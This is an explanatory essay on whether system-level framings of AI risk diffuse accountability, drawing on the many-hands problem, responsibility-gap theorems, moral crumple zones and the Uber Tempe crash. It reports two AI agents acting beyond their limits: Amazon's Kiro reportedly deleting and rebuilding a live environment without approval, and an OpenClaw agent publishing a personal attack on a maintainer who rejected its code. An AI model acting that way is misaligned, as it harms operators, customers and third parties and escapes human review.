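# Whether system-level framings of AI risk diffuse accountability and stall action

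## What is the charge against system-level framings of AI risk?

A system-level framing of AI risk attributes harm to the way people, organisations, rules and technology interact, rather than to one faulty part. The approach grew out of safety engineering and industrial research after the Second World War, and regulators, academics and AI companies have since adopted its vocabulary. Critics object that it spreads responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable for a failure or knows what to fix. The rival approach sorts risks into source-based categories, which are named after where the danger starts, such as a misaligned model, a malicious user or an accident.

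A small outage at Amazon can be attributed to either a faulty model or a careless user. According to *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, customers in one region of mainland China reportedly lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, for about 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Amazon's engineers had allegedly let Kiro, the company's own AI coding tool, make changes, and Kiro had reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of the working environment. Amazon publicly blamed user error instead, specifically misconfigured access controls, and added that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand.

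Employees who spoke to the press described a wider set of causes. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the AI's output did not go through the approval that a human colleague's work would usually need, and that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week. According to The Decoder, a senior employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two such outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies the second. The causes here include a permission setting, a missing approval and a management target, and changing either of the first two would probably have prevented the outage.

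These accounts contradict each other less than the public dispute suggests. They mostly differ over which fact to emphasize, but that choice matters because each emphasis points to a different fix, whether restricting the model, instructing the engineer, or changing the approval rules. Amazon diagnosed user error, but it then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a change to the system around the user.

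### Sorting by source, and safety as an emergent property

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind sort severe risks by source into four areas. Misuse means that a user intends harm. Misalignment means that the model knowingly acts against its developer's intent, while in a mistake the model does harm without knowing it. Structural risks arise when many actors interact and no single one is at fault. Each area groups dangers that call for similar countermeasures, though the researchers warn that the areas overlap. Kiro's reported deletion would probably count as a mistake. For mistakes, they recommend testing, staged deployment and automatic checks on an AI's actions, so even a source-based label can lead to changes in the arrangements around the model.

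People who prefer the system view usually start from the idea that safety is an emergent property. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, whose accident model STAMP underlies much of this work, told the trade magazine Control that such a property "arises when components interact within a larger context". Safety therefore belongs to an arrangement of parts, and nobody can find it by inspecting one part alone. In *Safety-III*, a 2026 paper on healthcare, Leveson gives the example of a gun, which is safe to fire in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, but not in a crowded mall, even though it is equally reliable in both places.

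Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies this point to AI. Engineers can measure a model's reliability from the model alone, but they cannot establish its safety without knowing where and how people use it. Reliability is not sufficient for safety, because someone can use an accurate face-recognition system to persecute a minority. It is not necessary either, since flying can stay safe when AI models predict the weather wrongly, because fresh measurements correct the predictions and pilots train for sudden changes.

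An emergent hazard can still have ordinary causes, such as a permission setting, and someone may have been responsible for getting that setting right. But some of the vocabulary invites suspicion. Leveson holds that there is no such thing as a root cause, and wants investigators to ask why the whole structure of controls failed to prevent the loss. Someone looking for a person to hold accountable can easily hear that as a refusal to say who was responsible.

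### What "responsible" means

Part of the disagreement comes from using "responsible" for several different relations. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) analyse the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, a person or an institution, and the occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. They distinguish four senses of "responsible for", which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

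| Sense | What it means | In the Amazon outage |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O, not necessarily the only or the main one | Kiro, the engineers who ran it and whoever set the permissions could all qualify |
| Role | A has a task, a moral duty or a legal duty concerning O | Whoever controls access to live systems and decides which changes need a second approval |
| Legal liability | A is open to punishment, or must pay compensation, for O | In negligence, someone would have to show a breached duty of care that caused harm; Amazon reports no customer inquiries |
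| Moral | A brought O about with control and foresight, and may deserve blame if A also fell short of a duty or a standard of care | Depends on who could have foreseen the deletion and chosen otherwise |

Role responsibility is a forward-looking duty to see that something is done or prevented. Liability and moral responsibility are backward-looking and concern blame, answers or payment for something that has already happened. Accountability adds a second party. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator or the public.

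The senses of responsibility depend on one another, but someone can be responsible in one sense without being responsible in the others. For causation, Porter and colleagues suggest a modest test: a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Most accidents have many causes by that test, so a long list of causes is not a sign of evasion. Being a cause is necessary but not sufficient for both liability and moral responsibility. Holding the relevant duty is not sufficient either, because a person can do the job properly and harm can still follow. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but on their view it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. An inquiry that stops at "Kiro did it" has therefore not yet identified anyone who can answer for the harm.

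A system-level account of AI risk is primarily a claim about causes, and it identifies more contributors to the risk. This does not by itself imply that any contributor has weaker duties or deserves less blame. Critics and defenders disagree about whether people draw that conclusion in practice.

### The case for the wider view

Supporters of system-level framings think these framings extend accountability rather than diffuse it. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf's May 2024 brief for the research institute Data & Society, defines a sociotechnical perspective as one that treats society and technology as a single system. The term comes from Tavistock Institute studies of a British coal mine, which traced disappointing output to new machinery that had broken up the small teams in which miners worked. Chen and Metcalf accept that technical work on AI, such as correcting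 a dataset or finding vulnerabilities, is necessary. But they argue that a purely technical perspective also narrows responsibility, which then "begins and ends with the technical system". In their view, a sociotechnical perspective keeps developers, the organisations that deploy a product, and regulators answerable after deployment for how it reshapes and sometimes harms the institutions that use it.

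Their cases are good evidence that the wider view finds things the narrow one misses. At Duke University Hospital, the designers of SepsisWatch, a machine-learning program that helps staff identify sepsis, had planned around physicians' diagnostic authority, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of operating it and interpreting its output. The specific remedy was to train those staff and build the program into their work. In another case, Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the US public health insurance program, to log their visits in a tracking app from 2016. Congress asked for the burden to be minimal but, by the brief's account, federal agencies gave little guidance, states wrote intrusive rules, and aides were left with a tool ill-suited to their jobs. Analyzing the code alone would have found none of this, and the wider analysis points to identifiable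 decisions by lawmakers and state officials.

The cases are weaker evidence for the claim about responsibility. Showing that designers, nurses and managers all shaped an outcome establishes causes, and perhaps duties, but not how much responsibility each one bears. Chen and Metcalf call developers, deployers and regulators accountable without saying how responsibility is divided among them. A critic can fairly reply that parties who share an undivided duty can always blame each other.

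Dobbe comes closer to a rule for dividing responsibility. The first International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts published in early 2025, warned that malfunctions can cause serious harm even when users intend none. Dobbe objects to focusing on the user's intentions. Once developers know that a kind of malfunction occurs, they can foresee it and a lay user often cannot, so those who develop or deploy the system are responsible for preventing it. Amazon's talk of user error is open to a similar reply. Its users were professionals, but someone above them decided how much an AI agent could change without a second approval.

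### Three claims inside the charge

What critics say against system-level framings comes down to three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. When a whole system produces a failure, no actor owns it.
2. When a whole system is the problem, no intervention looks tractable.
3. Powerful actors use system-level language to escape blame.

No author here argues all three, and some of the best support for the charge comes from people who hold a system-level view themselves.

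The most widely shared worry is about who is responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harms that are hard to trace to particular design choices, and responsibility that is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Philosophers call this kind of spread the problem of many hands. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that with autonomous agents responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". Nguyen and colleagues make the strongest claim, arguing that some arrangements of actors, systems and institutions make accountability impossible for as long as the arrangement lasts, whatever effort anyone makes.

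The researchers drew 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent had published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library who had rejected its code, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person behind it. The researchers detected 17 of the 20 conditions their questions test for. Several of the questions (whether the AI is a legal person, whether it can experience consequences) would get the same answer for any current AI system, so the count is less striking than it sounds, and the difficulty of identifying the operator is more troubling. The researchers also think a single organisation can cure diffusion of accountability within it by allocating responsibility clearly and tracking it.

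All of this concerns how people build, sell and run AI. It doesn't show that describing diffuse accountability makes it more diffuse, which critics of the framing need to show. In the Kiro case, one company made the tool, employed the engineers and ran the service, so every description left it clear which company was responsible, though responsibility within the company may have been unclear.

The clearest text on tractability is by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, who leave structural risks out of their plan because, they write, such risks are much harder for a developer to address and often need new norms or institutions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* similarly warns that governments may find no clear place to intervene if an ownerless agent becomes important to a fragile network. Neither point is quite an argument against thinking in systems. Shah and colleagues define structural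 risk as harm that no change to one person's behaviour, one model's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented, so these risks are by definition hard for a lone developer to address. Many system-level failures fall outside that definition, and some can be prevented by measures as tractable as requiring a second engineer to approve changes.

The objection is stronger against loose uses of the idea, because a manager who hears only that a problem is systemic doesn't learn what to do about it. Leveson complains that people have misused the term "systems approach" until it has become nearly meaningless, and Chen and Metcalf have to insist that "sociotechnical" is not a bucket for everything too hard to do.

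Even advocates of system-level language concede that powerful actors exploit it. Chen and Metcalf write that some technologists have arguably used "sociotechnical" to dismiss social difficulties as outside an engineer's job, which they regard as a reversal of the word's meaning. Porter and colleagues describe actors who hide behind the complexity and independence of an AI system to avoid legal and moral sanction. Nguyen and colleagues argue that stories presenting AI as inevitable or too complex to govern protect the people behind it by making governance look futile in advance. Their evidence comes mostly from the academic literature, with 27 coded passages there, 4 in the interviews and none in the OpenClaw material. This seems to be a diagnosis made by scholars more than something practitioners report, although people who benefit from such stories are less likely to report them.

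Amazon defended itself in the opposite way, calling the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", according to a Financial Times report relayed by Gizmodo. This narrow, source-based description drew attention away from the adoption target and the missing approval. To support the accusation of blame-shifting, a critic would have to show that system-level language protects powerful actors better than the phrase "user error" does.

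## How do many contributors make responsibility hard to locate?

The worry that nobody is responsible for a failure with many causes came into philosophy from the study of government. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a state's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The usual responses were to blame whoever stood at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the whole group, but Thompson thought both distorted the notion of responsibility. He preferred to keep judging officials individually, and to test their excuses, by what each had caused and what each could have chosen.

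### How every contributor can have an excuse

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. She adopted Joel Feinberg's idea that people deserve blame for harms they have caused through faulty actions, and worried that computers would make both the cause and the fault hard to see. Adding Thompson's criteria gives four conditions for blame: the person contributed to the harm, knew or should have known what they were doing, had enough control to do otherwise, and did something wrong.

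Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, revisits for machine learning. Only the first, "many hands", is about the number of contributors, which obscures who caused a harm. The other three are that calling errors "bugs" makes them look like a natural hazard of software, so nobody seems at fault; that people blame the computer, which is not a moral agent; and that companies own software but disclaim liability for it in their terms of service. Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels: companies where nobody makes all the development decisions, teams that build separate modules and borrow other people's code, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may be at fault instead of the code. Machine learning adds another layer, because developers now reuse whole trained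 models that many people helped build.

Cooper and colleagues imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that is 94% accurate in tests. Suppose a small firm made the program by adapting another company's general-purpose image model and sold it to a hospital, where it misses a tumour. It is hard to show who contributed to the error, because a bias in the original data may have grown at each later step. Knowledge of the risks is also scattered. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses an AI system may not know about a risk: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact in use. The hospital cannot retrain the model, and the model's maker does not choose the patients, so neither has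 full control. Finally, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. A program with 94% accuracy will make some mistakes, and its developers can say that this one was expected.

Thompson would reject several of these excuses. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a later essay on large organisations, he argues that ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options, but they still have to answer for the one they picked. The firm in the example could not have foreseen this tumour, but it could have asked which patients the original data left out.

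The "expected error" excuse also has limits. Cooper and colleagues point out that as tools improve and norms change, a bug once seen as inevitable can come to count as sloppy work, and that a large fall in accuracy after deployment may come from negligence. They call tracing harms through reused models an "addressable technical challenge", which seems fair if somebody kept records, but less so otherwise.

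Thompson writes that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, we could blame everyone as much as they deserve and still find that the harm exceeds the sum of their faults. He proposes that organisations appoint particular people to watch over their structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when it looks dangerous. If those people neglect this duty and disaster follows, we will know whom to blame. Thompson concedes that this adds still more contributors, and that the overseers must be both independent and well informed, which is awkward because the best information tends to come from friends on the inside.

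### Matthias's responsibility gap

Responsibility can also be hard to locate when few people are involved. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines break the link between control and responsibility. Normally, a manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified takes on both control of it and responsibility for it. If the device departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour in ways that neither party can predict. Neither has enough control, so it would be unjust to hold either responsible. Matthias also thought society would not give such machines up.

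One of his examples is an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had since changed its own settings. This kind of machine learns by trial and error, so its errors are part of how it works and do not show that anyone built it badly.

Matthias's gap would remain even if a single engineer designed, sold and operated this elevator, and a large team can have a problem of many hands even when its program is completely predictable. Dividing duties more clearly helps when too many people are involved, but it does not make a machine easier to predict.

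The responsibility gap Matthias describes may be narrower than it looks. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators if it had not properly advertised their dangers. By Thompson's standard, foreseeing the kind of error is enough for responsibility. Matthias thinks statistical knowledge does not help, because knowing that 97% of elevators perform close to their best does not rule out errors. That argument is reasonable when assigning blame for one particular error, but much less convincing when judging the decision to put the machine into service.

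AI agents can combine both problems. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists what may shape an agent's actions: instructions from the system's developer and the user, text the model itself generates, and input from tools, sensors and other agents. Nguyen and colleagues describe one example, the open-source agent OpenClaw, which has a five-layer supply chain joined by a software licence that disclaims all liability, and which can edit one of its own configuration files while it runs.

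### Three reviewers and a harmful release

The number of contributors alone can make responsibility hard to locate. For example, three reviewers decide whether a company should release a model. All three approve, and the release does harm. Under majority rule, changing one vote would not have stopped the release, because the other two approvals were enough. If each reviewer had held a veto, any one of them could have stopped it. A reviewer deciding alone could also have stopped it.

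In the formal literature, the majority vote produces a responsibility gap, since no individual is responsible, while the veto rule produces diffusion, since more than one person is responsible. Having a single approver avoids both. The reviewers may be equally careful or careless in all three cases, which differ only in how their decisions are combined.

When three reviewers approve a release under majority rule, each can say that it would have gone ahead anyway. Thompson answers that if this excuse works for one reviewer, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Porter and colleagues suggest a test on which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. By this test all three reviewers helped to cause the release, because any two approvals are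 sufficient and each is necessary to its pair. None of them could have prevented the release alone, but it does not follow that nobody contributed or that nobody did their job badly.

### What the theorems prove

Naumov and Tao (2025) generalise the problem in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, modelling a decision as a finite tree. At each branching point, one agent chooses, knowing all the earlier choices, and each end point has an outcome. They start from the principle, as Harry Frankfurt formulated it, that a person is morally responsible only if he could have done otherwise. They read this strictly, so an agent is responsible for an outcome only if the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

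An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path that led to it, the agent could have prevented it no matter what the others did. A mechanism allows diffusion if at least one path ends with two or more agents responsible. An agent is a dictator at a point if they can force any of the outcomes from there. In an elected dictatorship, every path passes through a point where some agent is a dictator, though different paths may have different dictators.

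Their main theorem is that any mechanism without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship. If such a mechanism has only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. But an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion, as American lawmaking illustrates. Congress can kill a bill or override a veto, so in this model it is a dictator from the start. Yet if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, both are responsible for the bill's failure because each could have made it law.

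A companion paper, Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), shows that when everyone has perfect information, a mechanism has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gap because somebody who could have forced any outcome could have forced a different one, and so is responsible for what happened. With imperfect information, the gap-free mechanisms lie strictly between two variants of elected dictatorship.

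These definitions give some strange results when the three reviewers vote in turn under majority rule and each sees the earlier votes. The release goes ahead in every row below.

| First reviewer | Second reviewer | Third reviewer | Who could have guaranteed a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Either | Nobody (a gap) |
| Approves | Rejects | Approves | The third reviewer |
| Rejects | Approves | Approves | The second and third (diffusion) |

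Under this definition, no reviewer is responsible if all three approve, but if the first dissents, the other two are responsible. Few people would assign blame this way. The definition identifies who held decisive power at some moment, which is useful for designing an approval process, but such power is only part of what makes someone culpable.

Changing the order of decisions sometimes makes it clear who is responsible. Jiang and Naumov's *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a dance team that must send a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles choose independently, pick three different colours, and are disqualified, though none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. Reordering doesn't help when a clemency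 board and a governor must both agree to spare a prisoner and both refuse, because neither could have saved him alone, whoever decides first.

Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) examines the further idea of holding someone responsible, roughly speaking, for the fact that nobody was responsible. A clemency board that decides before the governor would be responsible in this sense, because by supporting the petition it would have left the decision to the governor alone. Its role resembles that of Thompson's overseers, who answer for the structure in which other people decide.

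A table like the one above is enough to check a board of three for these defects, but checking a large mechanism is hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that, when a compact logical formula describes the mechanism, testing for the absence of diffusion is Π₂-complete and testing for the absence of gaps is Π₃-complete. Both problems are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

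The models leave out much of what happens in a real release decision. The diffusion theorem assumes that agents take turns, that they know everything that happened before, and that their choices alone determine the outcome. A reviewer in this setting cannot persuade a colleague, misread a test result or fail to read it. The models also leave out degrees of responsibility and professional duties. In practice, AI developers often don't know who all the other contributors are.

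For these reasons, the theorems do not show that a company must choose between a dictator and unaccountable committees. It can make one reviewer answer for the security tests and another for the medical evidence. Braham and van Hees, whose earlier result Jiang and Naumov mention, use "fragmentation" for cases in which different people are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. In the setting they studied, avoiding both gaps and fragmentation required a dictator. But any sensible division of duties produces more or less this kind of fragmentation. Thompson similarly recommends describing outcomes specifically. It may be possible to find who skipped the usual safety precautions even if no one person can be found responsible for an oil spill.

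### What people who build AI report

For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and academia about guidelines that ask them to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often did not think such questions were within their power, abilities or responsibility. They built products from existing modules and tended to see preventing harm as the job of the next or previous person in the chain. Some of this work fell to low-status staff. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the pattern as people taking responsibility only for components under their direct control.

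Widder and Nafus partly fault the guidelines, which assume that an engineer can see and control everything. They propose Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability", in which people start from their own position and ask what they owe others inside and outside the chain. This seems a better use of an engineer's time than a checklist about harms three companies away, though it relies on people noticing obligations that their employers may not reward them for meeting.

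*Many hands make many fingers to point* (Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2023) draws on 26 interviews across AI research, law and policy. Cisco Systems funded the work. Interviewees said that spreading design, development, deployment and regulation over many parties hinders accountability and leaves users without technical knowledge unable to contest a system that affects them. The researchers conclude that designers should make AI systems that people can challenge, question and adjust in use. An injured user could then challenge the system before anyone has worked out which contributor was at fault.

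Nguyen and colleagues divide the problem of many hands into diffusion of responsibility within an organisation, diffusion between organisations, "recursive" diffusion (as when agents create further agents), and the power of dominant firms to escape rules. They coded passages from the academic literature and from interviews with practitioners, which came from another of their projects. Diffusion between organisations came up in 24 passages from the literature and 24 from the interviews, and diffusion within an organisation in 25 and 23. Scholars and practitioners both readily describe the problem of many hands, though the researchers caution that these counts do not measure how common a problem is.

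Their more ambitious claim is that some arrangements rule accountability out. They argue that being accountable is a status, like being a company director, that institutions confer on those they expect to be capable of the role. If an arrangement contains no such actor, no one in it can be accountable, which they call "constitutive" unaccountability.

Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale. At one end, existing measures are enough, as with diffusion of responsibility inside a single company. Most conditions fall in the middle and would require changes to rules or incentives. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. Even there, lawmakers can assign liability to people regardless of fault, so the impossibility of holding the AI itself accountable does not excuse the people who built or deployed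 it.

### Does the description create the diffusion?

Most of this evidence suggests that the division of labour came before system-level framings. Thompson was writing about government officials, and Nissenbaum's four levels describe how companies were already producing software in the 1990s. The engineers in Widder and Nafus's interviews disclaimed responsibility by thinking only about their own component, which is nearly the opposite of a system-level framing.

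The components are also less separate than the engineers' attitude implies. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, analyse the parties to AI supply chains: providers of infrastructure, data and models, intermediaries, companies that deal directly with users, and users themselves. They argue that these chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would make failures easy to isolate and correct. One model's outputs become another's training data, and the result may not show where it came from. People divide responsibility as if the parts were independent, but failures spread from one to another. Regulators can make the same mistake. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), outside companies often supply the tools that AI agents depend on, but the core categories of the EU's AI Act do not cover these companies.

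Hopkins and colleagues argue that none of this is inevitable, because people created the supply chains and can redesign them. The lack of planning has encouraged an assumption of minimal responsibility, which benefits the more powerful parties. They also distinguish four things an injured party might want: recourse, which halts the harm; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention, which reduces it beforehand. Different parties may be able to provide each one. For example, a hospital can stop using a faulty diagnostic program today, even if only the model's maker can correct it and a court takes years to decide who pays.

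None of these studies compares people who use a system-level framing with people who do not, so they cannot rule out that the framing makes responsibility even harder to locate. An experiment to test this would have to keep the failure and the division of labour fixed and vary only whether the failure is described in system-level terms.

Thompson gives one case in which describing a failure impersonally seems to have done some damage. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks interviewed hundreds of people and recommended changes at the FBI, the CIA and other institutions, but declined to judge the individuals who had made the key decisions. "Our aim has not been to assign individual blame," it wrote in its report, but to give a full account and identify lessons. Thompson finds this puzzling, because wanting a full account seems like a reason to examine individual decisions.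 One of the co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. The commission had the access and the documents to say more about who decided what, but chose an impersonal account for political reasons.

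## Does blame settle on the operator nearest the failure?

The September 11 commission declined to judge individuals, but after accidents with automated machines the complaint is more often that one person takes nearly all the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. This is nearly the opposite of diffusion, because many people help to cause the failure but the public blames only the operator.

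### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes were shut off because a worker had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators thought there was too much water, so they switched off the backup pumps that had started automatically.

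That made the accident much worse, and Elish does not deny it. But the operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They could turn pumps on and off but could not see what the pumps were doing, which violates one of the conditions safety engineers set for control. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

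Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The Associated Press later led a story with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote early in its report that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

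The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, had more control. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The cockpit made the error harder to notice. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the control sticks, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.

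Elish accepts that the pilots had enough time and information to recover. French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of the crew's responses, their training and the aircraft's feedback. American news outlets focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

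Elish relies on a handful of news stories she chose herself, so her cases show that moral crumple zones occur but not how common they are. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The public mostly blamed the computer and its manufacturer. Apart from patients' reports of pain, the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator could see that something was wrong. Nissenbaum had used the same machine to illustrate the problem of many hands, because it was hard to say which programmer or executive was responsible, although people still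 knew which company to sue.

### How the last human action becomes the cause

Elish's account amounts to a sequence of five steps:

1. **Automation takes over the routine work.** On a modern Airbus, pilots spend more of their time monitoring systems than flying.
2. **The human keeps formal authority.** US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this, however much of the flying the software does.
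3. **Attention and skill fade.** The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, and had little practice at recovering from a stall by hand.
4. **The system hands back control late.** It does so in the unusual situations its designers did not plan for, when the operator has least time to work out what is happening.
5. **The operator's response becomes the cause.** Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that has officially malfunctioned.

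Psychologists have good evidence for the third step. People supervise automation badly, and they miss more failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable system tends to have a less attentive supervisor. The last step depends on how investigators and regulators define a malfunction, and they could define it differently. Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot be held accountable. She objects that "human error" nearly always refers to the operator's error, although errors by designers and managers are human errors too.

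### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

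| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has her eyes on the road |
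| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer, with the car at 39 mph |

Several of Uber's design decisions contributed to this. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it never detected that Herzberg was crossing the road. Engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during tests because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

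Managers had weakened the human safeguard as well. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

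Vasquez was still partly to blame. A television show streamed on her phone for the whole trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to avoid hitting her. Vasquez told them she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that is true, Uber played a larger part in her distraction, though she still wasn't watching the road.

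The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Yet none of its six recommendations was about drivers' conduct alone. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. Naming a cause close to the crash while directing remedies at organizations further from it is sensible if the aim is to prevent the next death, but readers who stop at "probable cause" will miss most of what the agency found.

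By then, Uber had made many of the changes itself. It went back to two people per car, installed cameras that send an alert when a driver looks away for several seconds, and found a way to keep Volvo's braking on. Uber had put two people in each car before, so it is hard to argue that the company could not have known what to do.

### Who paid for it

The legal consequences were much more lopsided than the investigators' findings. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests in the state. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of another county. In a March 2019 letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She also recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB published its full findings on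 Uber's safety culture eight months later.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, it was "not a question of if but when" (Newsday, 2023). The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

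Vasquez meets the conditions for blame that Nissenbaum and Thompson set out, because she contributed to the death, knew the rule, and could have watched the road but did not. But Uber's managers could foresee this kind of failure at least as well as she could, since they had already caught 18 drivers failing in the same way. The case for calling her a moral crumple zone is that she alone faced criminal blame, and it doesn't depend on her being innocent.

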